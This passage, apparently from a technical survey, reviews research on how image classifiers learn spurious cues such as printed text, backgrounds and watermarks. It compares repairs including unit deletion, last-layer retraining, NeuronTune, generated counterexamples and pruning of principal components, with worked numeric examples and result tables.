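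Some training methods encourage duplicate units. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step. If the share is 30%, information held by one unit is missing 30% of the time, but information copied across three units is missing only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Morcos and colleagues argue that such copying can make a network robust to dropout, but that training doesn't encourage more copies than the dropout share requires. In small networks they trained on handwritten digits with dropout of 10%, 20% or 30%, training accuracy barely fell as they deleted units up to that share. Beyond that share, networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated much faster than networks trained on the true labels. Standard ResNets don't use dropout, so any copies in them need another explanation.

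Networks seem to contain considerable redundancy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that different units represented some of the same features, which made the network less sensitive to damage. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) cites ablation studies that removed more than 85% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance. But parameters are individual weights, and a network can have many superfluous weights without having duplicate text units. It is unknown how many of the 300 text units in the ResNet-18 were duplicates.

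### The dispute over selective units

Duplicates are also relevant to an older debate about whether units that respond to only one thing matter to a network. If such units don't matter, there is little reason to expect that deleting text units will change the network's behaviour.

Morcos and colleagues measured how specific each unit is to a class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

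Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on trucks and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then deleted units one at a time and compared the damage from each deletion with the unit's selectivity.

In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by deleting it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for colour photographs, it was −0.428, so deleting the less selective units did more damage, although nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, deleting selective units did no more damage than deleting others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

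Zhou and colleagues confirmed the result for overall accuracy but disagreed about what it means. Overall accuracy is an average over classes, so it can hide a large loss on a single class. Deleting the bed unit reduced accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points, but that loss lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points. Deleting a unit that responds to waterfalls had an even larger effect, a drop of 50 points on the class "waterfall". When they compared selectivity with the largest loss on any single class, they found that deleting more selective units caused larger losses.

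Barrett, Morcos and colleagues accepted that a unit's selectivity was related to its importance for a class, but described the relationship as relatively weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

Both sides agree that deleting one unit rarely affects overall accuracy, and that some units matter a lot to some classes. They disagree about how well selectivity predicts which units those are. Zhou and colleagues used measures of what a unit responds to to predict which class its deletion would harm most. They fitted the predictor on three networks and tested it on two others. Concept labels were informative but still wrong for most units, giving the right class 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for guessing among 365 classes.

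Redundancy may explain part of the disagreement, because a selective unit looks unimportant when deleted alone if other units duplicate it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this problem for single-unit studies in general. It mentions a study that reached the same conclusion as Morcos and colleagues about single units but found selectivity beneficial when many units were deleted together.

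Zhou and colleagues also deleted units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Deleting five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40, while deleting random units made almost no difference. The evidence for a class was therefore spread unevenly across several units. If the evidence from text is distributed similarly, an engineer would have to delete a fair number of well-chosen units to remove most of its influence.

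*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that ablation tests a network that was trained with the unit present. It therefore can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit in the first place. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selectivity matters for learning in the first passes through the data, so a unit could be important early in training and dispensable by the end.

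Class selectivity is a poor measure of text units, so none of this settles their case. A unit that responds only to printed words, and equally to all of them, may be active on every class and have a selectivity near zero. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features. Zhou and colleagues measured how well units match a concept, and found that this was less strongly linked to class damage than class selectivity was. They suggest that a unit for one concept contributes to many classes, which seems likely for text.

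### Whether later layers make up for a deletion

Copies are active before the deletion. Later layers could also compensate for it, meaning that units which were inactive become active once the deleted unit is gone. This can happen without any change to the weights. Suppose an early unit detects letters with activation 1, a main text unit also has activation 1, and a backup text unit computes

backup = max(0, letters − main)

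While the main unit is active, the backup unit's activation is 1 − 1 = 0. If an engineer deletes the main unit, the backup rises to 1 and passes on the same information. A search for units that respond to text would miss the backup, because it is inactive in the intact network.

There is only weak evidence that other units in a vision model compensate when one is deleted. Zhou and colleagues use the word "compensation" for a similar-looking effect. When they trained AlexNet with dropout on its last convolutional layer, units in that layer became less important to individual classes, and units in the layer before became more important. But this happened during training, which adjusted all the weights to suit the dropout, so we can infer little from it about deleting a unit from a finished network.

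*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that a network recovered to within 4 percentage points of its original performance after losing about 80% of the filters in its most important layers. The recovery came from further training, which could adapt the remaining filters to the loss.

A simple test would be to delete a text unit, run the lettered pictures again and check whether any later unit responds more strongly to text than before. A stronger response would suggest compensation, while no change would suggest ordinary copies. An increase would still need to be checked against a control, because the replacement value can itself disturb later layers, as Li and Janson found in a language model. Compensation by later units can't explain why accuracy barely changes after a deletion in the last layer, because only the class scores come after it. The reason there must be something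 else, such as copies or a unit that never mattered.

### A few critical units on Waterbirds

The evidence so far suggests that a cue may influence predictions through many units. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* seems to find the opposite, reporting that a few channels in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds strongly affect accuracy on the minority groups (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water).

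The researchers ranked all the network's channels twice, once by the size of their weights and once by their gradients, computed separately for each group of images. They then set the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured how much accuracy changed in each group. With the gradient ranking, the largest change in a minority group was 11.96 percentage points, compared with 2.15 in a majority group. These are large effects for so few channels, since a ResNet-50 has more than 26,000.

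However, they measured this on the training images, because the study is about memorisation: whether a network gets unusual training examples right by storing something particular to them. On test images, the effect was much smaller. The table gives the size of the change in percentage points when they zeroed the channels with the largest weights:

| Channels zeroed | Waterbird on land, training | Waterbird on land, test | Landbird on water, training | Landbird on water, test |
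|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 1.25 | 4.90 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 7.15 | 0.31 | 3.07 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 10.72 | 0.31 | 1.63 | 2.17 |

Accuracy on the minority groups in the training images nearly always fell. Zeroing ten channels changed it by about 20 points for landbirds on water and 9 points for waterbirds on land.

The change of 10.72 points amounts to only six pictures, because the training set has just 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. The network also did poorly on these groups to begin with. Even on the training pictures, it correctly classified only 69.6% of waterbirds on land and 47.8% of landbirds on water, and the latter is worse than guessing. Memorisation can explain why test accuracy was lower still, at 57.0% and 35.7%, but not why the network failed on so many training pictures.

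Minority images may also be easier to disturb because their scores are closer to the decision boundary, whatever the deleted channels represent. In the first worked example, a clear truck scores 3.4 when the word is right and −0.2 when it is wrong, so a change of 0.5 can flip only the second answer. Any influential channel would therefore seem to matter more to minority groups. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because minority test images should be about as close to the boundary as minority training images, yet zeroing the channels changed the test results much less. That difference between training and test results is the study's best evidence that the channels store something about particular training pictures.

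The study's large gain in test accuracy came from training, not from deleting channels. At the start of each pass through the data, the researchers copied the network and zeroed about three of the copy's channels (0.01%). They then trained the full network to produce features similar to the copy's while still learning the correct labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%, and on CelebA from 47.0% to 57.8% with the gradient ranking.

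It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the critical channels. Replacing one part of the training loss with a more common one cut the Waterbirds result from 80.9% to 71.3%, with the same share of channels zeroed. Training for 10 passes instead of 20 gave 55.0%, which is worse than no treatment. The comparisons vary the share of channels zeroed and several other settings, but they don't include a copy with random channels zeroed. Without that comparison, the gain might come from training against any slightly damaged copy.

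The critical channels are compatible with a widely spread cue, because they appear to have a different function from text units. A text unit pushes the score towards the wrong class when the word and the object conflict, so deleting it should raise accuracy on those images. Deleting the critical channels lowered accuracy on the conflicting training images, so these channels were helping the network classify those exceptions correctly. The experiments therefore locate something closer to a memory of the exceptions than to the spurious features that the abstract places in a small set of neurons. Mixed units and copies could still carry the background cue, and Tsoy and Konstantinov find that shortcut learning is distributed over the whole network. Deleting the critical channels to remove the cue would probably lose some of the memorised exceptions and leave most of the reliance on backgrounds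 in place.

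## How a shortcut spreads over layers, and what retraining recovers

Mixed units and duplicates explain how a cue can survive the deletion of some units in a layer. A shortcut can also involve many layers, and a network that learns one may fail to learn or keep some core features. Tsoy and Konstantinov measured both effects by swapping parts between a network that had learned a shortcut and one that had not.

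### Swapping parts between two networks

They prepared two versions of the same training data. In the skewed version, the cue nearly always matches the class. In the balanced version, which they call clean, the cue is still present but random, so a network gains nothing by using it. They tested every network on balanced images and measured the damage from the shortcut as the error of the network trained on skewed data minus the error of the one trained on balanced data.

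Take an invented case in which the skewed network gets 25% of the test images wrong and the balanced network 5%, so the damage is 20 points. Divide each network into its last layer, which computes the class scores, and everything before it, which supplies the features. Swapping the parts gives two hybrids:

| Features trained on | Last layer trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | Balanced data | 5% |
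| Balanced data | Skewed data | 7% |
| Skewed data | Balanced data | 10% |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 25% |

Encoding is the error that disappears when the features come from balanced training but the last layer still trains on skewed data. Here it is 25 − 7 = 18 points, or 90% of the damage. The last layer can use the cue more easily when the features come from skewed training than when they come from balanced training.

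Forgetting is the error that remains when the last layer is trained on balanced data but uses skewed features. Here it is 10 − 5 = 5 points, or 25% of the damage. The cue doesn't help predict the label in balanced data, so the extra error comes from core features that are missing or too weak.

The two percentages add up to more than 100% because each comes from a different way of splitting the same 20 points. One split leaves 2 points after subtracting encoding's share, and the other leaves 15 after subtracting forgetting's share.

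Tsoy and Konstantinov divided their networks into six blocks of layers. They trained a main network and its hybrid side by side, starting from the same weights. Both used the same photographs, one in the skewed version and the other in the balanced version. After each step, the hybrid copied the shared blocks from the main network and kept its own updates only for the rest. Every block therefore adapted gradually to its neighbours, with the same settings and the same amount of training. If they had instead retrained parts of a finished network, differences in the training procedure could have affected the results.

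### What each block contributes

The experiments used three cues: a handwritten digit in the corner of small photographs from CIFAR-10, the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA. The digit was either faint or strong. The cue matched the class in either about 15 of every 16 training images or about 127 of every 128.

They tested two older convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, a more modern one, ConvNeXt-T, and a small vision transformer, DeiT-Ti. The main experiments used networks pretrained on ImageNet. With strong digits at the higher rate, the error rose from 4.3% to 25.3% for ResNet-18 and from 7.2% to 52.4% for VGG-11.

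No single block accounted for all of the damage. When one block came from balanced training and the other five trained on skewed data, the most effective block prevented 66.0% of the damage from strong digits in ResNet-18 and 76.4% in ConvNeXt-T. The shares of the six ResNet-18 blocks add up to 144%, so they overlap. For forgetting, the six shares add up to only 11%. If just one block trains on skewed data, the other five can make up for nearly all of what it loses.

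Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcut learning is spread over the whole network. But the spread is uneven, since one block in ConvNeXt-T could prevent three quarters of the damage.

Blocks also affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. On CelebA, VGG-11 had an error of 21.3% after skewed training, but 32.5% when its fifth block came from balanced training instead. The researchers tentatively suggest that this block was poorly suited to carrying the cue, so the blocks around it mixed the cue with core features and corrupted them.

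To account for the overlap, the researchers also swapped the first block, then the first two, and so on, and recorded how much each block added. These are the results for ResNet-18 at the higher rate, as percentages of the damage:

| Block | Digits: encoding | Digits: forgetting | Waterbirds: encoding | Waterbirds: forgetting | CelebA: encoding | CelebA: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
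| 1 (first convolution) | 2.4 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 0.9 | 11.7 | 1.1 | −3.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 26.1 | 1.8 | 18.9 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 45.6 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 2.5 | 23.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 19.3 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 64.5 | 15.9 |
| 6 (last layer) | 0.1 | 76.1 | 0.4 | 67.0 | 6.2 | 80.2 |

Networks generally encode the cue in earlier layers and forget core features in later ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov call these layers "shallow" and "deep", but "shallow" describes ResNet-18 only loosely, because most of its encoding happens in the fourth and fifth blocks. In DeiT-Ti, the second and third blocks account for 80% of the encoding of digits.

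The dataset and the architecture together explain more than 80% of the variation in where encoding happens, so an engineer can't use one network to work out which layer to search for text units in another.

### What deletion cannot restore

Deleting a unit only removes information from a network. If skewed training has left the network with poor features for recognising trucks, deleting every unit that responds to the word "truck" will not improve them. In the invented case, the hybrid with skewed features still had an error of 10% after its last layer was trained on balanced data. Deleting cue detectors while keeping the old last layer would probably do no better.

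The table gives a rough estimate of this limit. For ResNet-18 with strong digits, forgetting in the first five blocks accounts for 24% of the damage, or about 5 of 21 points. Without earlier training on ImageNet, the error rose from 7.0% to 48.4%, and forgetting in these blocks accounts for a larger loss of about 11 points.

The text classifier that Hernandez and colleagues repaired was also a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. Its loss from forgetting was probably smaller, because only half of its training pictures had a name on them. The 11.1-point gap leaves out most of this loss because, as explained earlier, weak core features lower the reference accuracy too.

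### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson are more optimistic about the features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), they argue that networks usually learn the core features well but that the last layer gives too much weight to the spurious cue.

Deep Feature Reweighting, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, retrains only the last layer on a small set balanced by class and cue, much as Le and colleagues did with the skin classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

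| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

These results are close to those of Group DRO, which retrains the whole network and needs the cue labelled in every training image. Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

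In a second, more direct test of the features, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Its worst-group accuracy on mixed backgrounds was 38.4%, because misleading backgrounds outweighed the birds. But the network could still recognise the birds, reaching 94% on plain grey backgrounds, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

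However, the network had already trained on ImageNet, so training on Waterbirds may have contributed little to its bird features. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) compared a last layer fitted directly to ImageNet features with one fitted after training on Waterbirds. The extra training improved worst-group accuracy by only 1.8 points, to 95.0%. The paper used two groups instead of the usual four, so its figures are higher. Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a network learns core features despite a shortcut.

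Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit as the cue in one half and the core feature in the other. When the digit always matched the class, worst-group accuracy was 0%. If the core feature was another digit or a piece of clothing, a new last layer could still recover it, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched in 99% of the pictures, a new last layer could recover even the photographs, so a few exceptions in the training data seem to make a large difference.

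### How far the two results agree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as forgetting. The last row of the layer table gives the share of the damage that disappears when the last layer trains on balanced data, which is nearly the same test as last-layer retraining. Across the three cues and four pretrained architectures, this share was between 67% and 88% at the higher rate. Tsoy and Konstantinov count it as forgetting, but the last layer only weights features that earlier layers supply. A more natural reading is that the last layer gave those features the wrong weights, as Kirichenko and colleagues argue.

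The rest of the damage, between about 12% and 33%, comes from the features themselves. This part may be hard to see on standard Waterbirds because the correlation is weaker. When the background matched the bird in about 15 of 16 images, ResNet-18 lost only 6.4 points. If a third of that loss came from the features, it would be about 2 points, which is easy to miss when comparing separate experiments.

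Last-layer retraining also falls short when the network's features favour the cue more heavily. ImageNet classifiers tend to classify by texture instead of shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on pictures with their natural texture removed, but a network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%.

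Ye and colleagues derived a condition for when retraining the last layer should work. Their model is a two-layer linear network in which the core feature and the cue both predict the label with some random error. Write *c*² for the variance of the core feature's error and *s*² for that of the cue's. The lowest training loss then gives the core feature a share of the weight equal to

α = *s*² / (*c*² + *s*²)

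If the core feature's error variance is three times the cue's, α is 0.25. If the network blends both into one feature in this proportion, the new last layer has to multiply the blend by about four to restore the core signal, which also multiplies the random variation from the cue. A smaller weight reduces this noise but leaves the core signal weak. As with the mixed unit, no choice of weight in the last layer can solve this problem.

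In one test on Waterbirds, where the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of the training images, some of the birds were given wrong labels. With 10% wrong labels, worst-group accuracy after retraining fell from 95.0% to 87.6%. A last layer fitted directly to ImageNet features scored 5.5 points higher, so training on the birds had made the features worse.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of minority images from 5% to 100% of the number of majority images, in both the original training and the retraining. Retraining gave a significant gain only when its images were better balanced than the original training images.

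This seems to conflict with MAIA's first step, in which refitting on biased pictures raised accuracy by 4.8 points. The penalty on the weights may explain the difference, since Hill and colleagues used none. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also reports gains from refitting on the original training data with a strong penalty, but warns that a network may not separate core and spurious features when data are limited or the two are similarly complex.

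### Deleting units and then retraining

*NeuronTune* combines deletion with retraining. It flags a unit if its median activation within a class is higher on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. It sets the units flagged for any class to zero, refits the last layer on equal numbers of images per class, and repeats both steps. Of the resulting models, it picks the one with the largest sum of absolute differences between the medians.

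| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Class-balanced refitting, no deletion | 82.7% | 53.9% |
| Deletion and refitting on training images | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| Deletion and refitting on held-out images | 92.5% | 87.3% |

The second and third rows use the same images for refitting, so the deletion itself added 9.5 points on Waterbirds and 29.2 on CelebA. No row shows deletion with the original last layer, which would be the closest comparison with the text experiment. Average accuracy fell by about 3 points on Waterbirds and by 4 to 5 on CelebA.

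Weakening the flagged units by multiplying their activations by 0.2 did not help on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 73.0% when the units were left unchanged. The refitted layer can undo this scaling by making the units' weights five times as large, but no weight can restore a unit that is always zero.

The theory behind *NeuronTune* promises less than these results suggest. It uses a linear model in which the cue agrees with the label with probability *p*. Ordinary training then gives the cue a weight of

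*z* = (2*p* − 1) · *c*² / (*c*² + *s*²)

and gives the core feature 1 − *z*. With *p* = 0.95 and *c*² nine times *s*², the cue gets 0.81 and the core feature 0.19, while an unbiased model would have 0 and 1. The paper proves that deletion and refitting raise the core feature's weight to about *z*, here 0.81, but leave the cue's weight unchanged. When the cue contradicts the core feature, the combined signal goes from 0.19 − 0.81 = −0.62, a wrong answer, to roughly zero, a toss-up.

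The proof also assumes that every unit responds about equally to the core feature and the cue. Taken literally, this would make their weights equal in the original model too, contradicting the 0.19 and 0.81 that the theory starts from. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

The researchers also found that the method depends on held-out images. When they used training images to flag the units, worst-group accuracy was only 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. They suggest that the network had memorised patterns in the training images. On Waterbirds, accuracy may also have been lower because the training set is less balanced than the held-out set, as Hill and colleagues point out. CelebA's held-out set is not better balanced than its training set, so memorisation probably matters there.

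### Training on generated counterexamples

Retraining the whole network can in principle restore forgotten features, provided the training images no longer reward the shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, create such images with a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation:

1. An image generator alters a training picture until the classifier changes its answer.
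2. A teacher, who may be a person or another program, judges whether the object itself has changed or only something irrelevant.
3. If the change is irrelevant, the altered picture joins the training data under its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats.

In one test, the classifier had to tell smiling faces from serious ones, and the visibility of a copyright tag in the corner depended on the expression. The generator at first changed the classifier's answer by altering the tag, but after the repair it had to alter the mouth.

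Bender and colleagues compared their method with last-layer retraining and with P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which they class among methods that identify and prune spurious features. Neither deletes single units; both work on directions. The comparison also leaves out Explanation Pruning, a closer relative of unit deletion that the paper cites. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue, in per cent:

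| Task (cue) | Original | Last-layer retraining | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (copyright tag) | 51.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital) | 55.3 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Ovarian follicle type (size) | 65.9 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

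Counterexamples did best on four of the five tasks. Last-layer retraining barely helped with the copyright tag, even though the tag is a simple cue in a fixed place. The first four tasks had only 1,000 images each, very few of which broke the correlation, and last-layer retraining improved with more images. So a shortage of data explains at least part of its poor result, and forgotten features may explain some of the rest.

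The comparison is slightly uneven. The competing methods received perfect labels for the cue, which Bender and colleagues describe as a disadvantage for their own method. But in most experiments, their method used a teacher network trained on additional data without the spurious correlation, which few engineers repairing a classifier have. On the square task, a human teacher also clearly improved the classifier, while a teacher who answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. The choice of generator matters just as much. One alternative gave no improvement on the square task but did almost as well as the preferred generator on the copyright tag.

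### The data that each repair needs

Deleting text units, as in the 2022 experiment, requires descriptions of the units and some labelled validation images, none of which has to contain misleading text. Last-layer retraining requires images in which the cue and the class disagree, with labels for both. *NeuronTune* doesn't need labels for the cue, but it requires held-out images with class labels, and the cue has to cause errors in some of them. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation can work even if the cue matches the class in every training image, but it requires a good image generator, a competent teacher and repeated training of the whole network.

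The extra data are very easy to make for printed text. Printing each of the ten class names on a copy of every text-free photograph that Hernandez and colleagues held back would give about 5,000 images in which the word does not predict the object. An engineer could refit the last layer on these images to set a new weight for each text unit. An engineer who still has the training photographs could instead print random names on those and retrain the whole network, which is the only one of these repairs that could also restore core features lost in the earlier layers.

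## Removing directions and learned features instead of units

If a unit responds to both the cue and the object, an engineer has to either keep the cue or lose evidence about the object. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) acknowledge in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* that their method of pruning units can eliminate a flawed strategy only if the units behind it are separate from those behind the valid one. They propose pruning directions instead.

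A direction is a weighted combination of many units, treated as one feature. Write *a* for the list of a layer's activations and *u* for a list of weights, scaled so that its length is 1. The strength of the direction in an image is *u* · *a*, and removing the direction means

*a* → *a* − (*u* · *a*) *u*

Deleting a unit is the special case of removing a direction *u* in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Other choices of *u* can remove a mixed unit's response to a word while keeping its response to the object, as long as the layer's other units help distinguish the two.

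### Weakening whatever clean images do not use

Linhardt and colleagues consider an engineer who receives a finished model from someone else, along with some images on which it works well. None of these images contains the cue, so the engineer cannot search for units that respond to it. Their method therefore weakens every unit in proportion to how little the model uses it on those images.

Suppose unit *i* feeds a later unit through a weight, and the engineer multiplies that weight by a factor *c* between 0 and 1. On clean images, the later unit should receive nearly the same input as before, which favours a *c* close to 1. But the connection should also be as weak as possible in case an unseen cue activates the unit, which favours a *c* close to 0. The method minimises the sum of the two costs:

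(1 − *c*)² · E[aᵢ²] + λ · *c*²

Here E[aᵢ²] is the unit's average squared activation on the clean images, and λ sets the strength of the pruning. The formula assumes that the unit's activation is independent of how strongly the model's output reacts to the later unit. The derivative with respect to *c* is −2(1 − *c*) · E[aᵢ²] + 2λ*c*, and setting it to zero gives

cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)

With λ = 0.1, a unit that detects horses and has an average squared activation of 4 keeps 4 / 4.1 = 98% of its strength. A unit that detects copyright tags barely activates on clean images, so its average is perhaps 0.01 and it keeps 0.01 / 0.11 = 9%. But a mixed unit that responds to both horses and tags also has an average of 4, so it keeps 98% of its response to tags.

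To deal with mixed units, Linhardt and colleagues apply the same rule to principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them on the clean images. For each component *k*, the method measures how far an image lies from the average along that component, hₖ, and multiplies hₖ by E[hₖ²] / (E[hₖ²] + λ). It then converts the results back into unit activations.

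Suppose two mixed units rise and fall together with the evidence for a horse, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 4. A tag raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. If their weights in the class score are 0.8 and 0.2, the tag adds 0.6 to the score. Pruning unit by unit keeps 98% of both, so the tag still adds 0.59. Pruning by principal component instead acts on the scaled sum and difference of the two units. On clean images, the sum has a variance of 8 and the difference never varies, so the rule keeps 99% of the sum and none of the difference. The tag changes only the difference, so its effect disappears, and the horse signal is almost unchanged.

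### Tests with a hidden cue

Linhardt and colleagues tested both versions on models with known cues but kept the cues out of the pruning step. They pruned with 700 correctly classified clean images per class, repeating images when a class had fewer, and chose the strongest pruning that reduced validation accuracy by at most 5%. The validation images were also clean, which avoids the bias that truthful names introduced into the text experiment's stopping rule.

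They ran every model on the same test images twice, once clean (0% contaminated) and once with the cue added to every image of every class (100% contaminated). The table gives the results of pruning components:

| Task | Cue | Share of the affected class's training images with the cue | Result on contaminated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten handwritten digits | Three pixels in the corner of eights | 70% | Almost no difference from clean images |
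| Eight types of skin lesion | Coloured patch | 1.5% | Gain of more than 10 points, but a gap remains |
| Carton against crate, envelope or packet | Watermark and web address | 43.8% | Best method for crate and packet, second to retraining for envelope |
| Mountain bike against tandem | Grey frame | 2.8% | No gain |

The original digit network lost about 30% of its accuracy on contaminated images. The pruned network lost about 4% on both clean and contaminated digits, and Linhardt and colleagues found that gentler pruning would have repaired the network without this loss. With the grey frame, the original model may have had too little to gain from pruning because the cue did it little harm.

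The skin images show the differences between methods better than the digits, on which even ordinary retraining with clean images worked. On the skin images, retraining the whole network raised clean accuracy but barely changed contaminated accuracy, because training on images without patches doesn't penalise a network for using patches. Pruning components was the only method that gained more than 10 points on the contaminated skin images, and it also preserved clean accuracy.

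The largest measured repair was in a language model. Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive film reviews in a training set. The trained model classified 92.4% of ordinary reviews correctly, but only 50% when every test review ended with the sentence. Pruning components lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews to 90.1% and raised it to 88.8% on reviews ending with the sentence, closing 92% of the gap by the measure used for the text experiment. The cue was a single fixed sentence, which is probably easier to isolate than ten different class names.

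This kind of pruning can make a classifier worse on some images, as a test on CelebA shows. A classifier for blond hair counted shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. Pruning components reduced this effect and helped the classifier find blond people among men and among people wearing ties. But it found fewer blond people in blurred pictures and among people wearing hats. When hair is hard to see, weak cues such as make-up may be the best evidence left, and the pruning had removed some of them because the classifier hardly used them on the clean images.

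### When pruning units is enough

Linhardt and colleagues used the digits again and varied the cue to find out when units are the wrong thing to prune. They marked the eights with the three pixels, blurred them, cut off their lower part or shifted their colour. They then pruned each network using only 50 clean images per class.

Pruning components gave high accuracy for all four cues, while pruning units worked for the three added pixels but reduced accuracy for the other three cues. The networks, clean images and pruning rule were the same, so the difference comes from pruning components instead of units.

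Linhardt and colleagues suspected that the added pixels affect only a few units, so they measured how concentrated each cue's effect was. For an image with and without the cue, they computed

concentration = ‖a_cue − a‖₂ / ‖a_cue − a‖₁

The ratio divides the square root of the summed squares of the changes by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 if only one unit changes and 0.1 if 100 units change equally. The change was most concentrated for the added pixels, which fits their explanation.

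A printed class name is also a local addition to the picture, so removing units may work better against it than against a background or a camera setting. But letters share strokes and edges with ordinary objects, and ten names affect more units than one fixed mark. The digit networks had only two convolutional layers, of 8 and 16 channels, so their results don't show where a ResNet-18 falls between the two extremes.

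### A separate set of components for each class

Pruning everything that clean images don't use is a blunt instrument when an engineer can identify the cue. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, look for cues among the principal components of a single class. They take each last-layer unit's contribution to the class score (activation times weight) and compute the principal components of these contributions over the class's training images. The class score is then a sum:

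score(*k*) = constant + α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

Each α is the contribution of one component. For "hummingbird", the second component responds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images. Singla and Feizi's method missed the feeder because the five leading units for the class respond to similar images. Neuhaus and colleagues also point out that a network with 2,048 units for 1,000 classes has to share units between classes, and that some units in Singla and Feizi's data count as core for one class and spurious for another. Deleting such a unit to help the second class would harm the first.

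A person still has to recognise the cues. Neuhaus and colleagues selected ten components per class and showed a labeller heatmaps, the training images with the highest α, and a generated picture of what each component responds to. One labeller needed about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

The SpuFix correction subtracts a spurious component's contribution to a class score when that contribution is positive and otherwise leaves the score alone. Suppose a picture of a bee on a feeder scores 9 for "hummingbird" and 6 for "bee", and the feeder component supplies 4 of the 9. The hummingbird score falls to 5 and the other class scores stay the same, so the model answers "bee".

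Neuhaus and colleagues tested it on photographs that show the cue without the object, 75 for each of 100 cues. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a random picture of the class scores higher for that class than a random picture with only the cue. A model that ignored the cue would score close to 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows how much of the distance to 1 the correction covered:

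| Model | Accuracy before → after | Average AUC before → after | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 | 36% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% → 84.8% | 0.803 → 0.819 | 8% |
| ViT-B | 81.1% → 81.1% | 0.850 → 0.859 | 6% |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 | 21% |
| EVA-G/14 CLIP | 89.8% → 89.8% | 0.919 → 0.925 | 7% |

Neuhaus and colleagues found the components in the first model, which had been trained to resist tiny input changes. For the other models, they looked for the direction that best tracked each α across the class's training images, without new labels. A direction matched this way may capture only part of the cue, which could explain why the gains are smaller.

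The first row probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers chose the test photographs by ranking 9 million images by the same α that SpuFix later cuts off in that model, so the test favours pictures that the correction can handle. The small loss of accuracy is partly a sign that the correction works. In some test images of "puck", the puck is outside the cropped picture, and the original model had answered correctly from the surroundings.

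### Separating reading from seeing in CLIP

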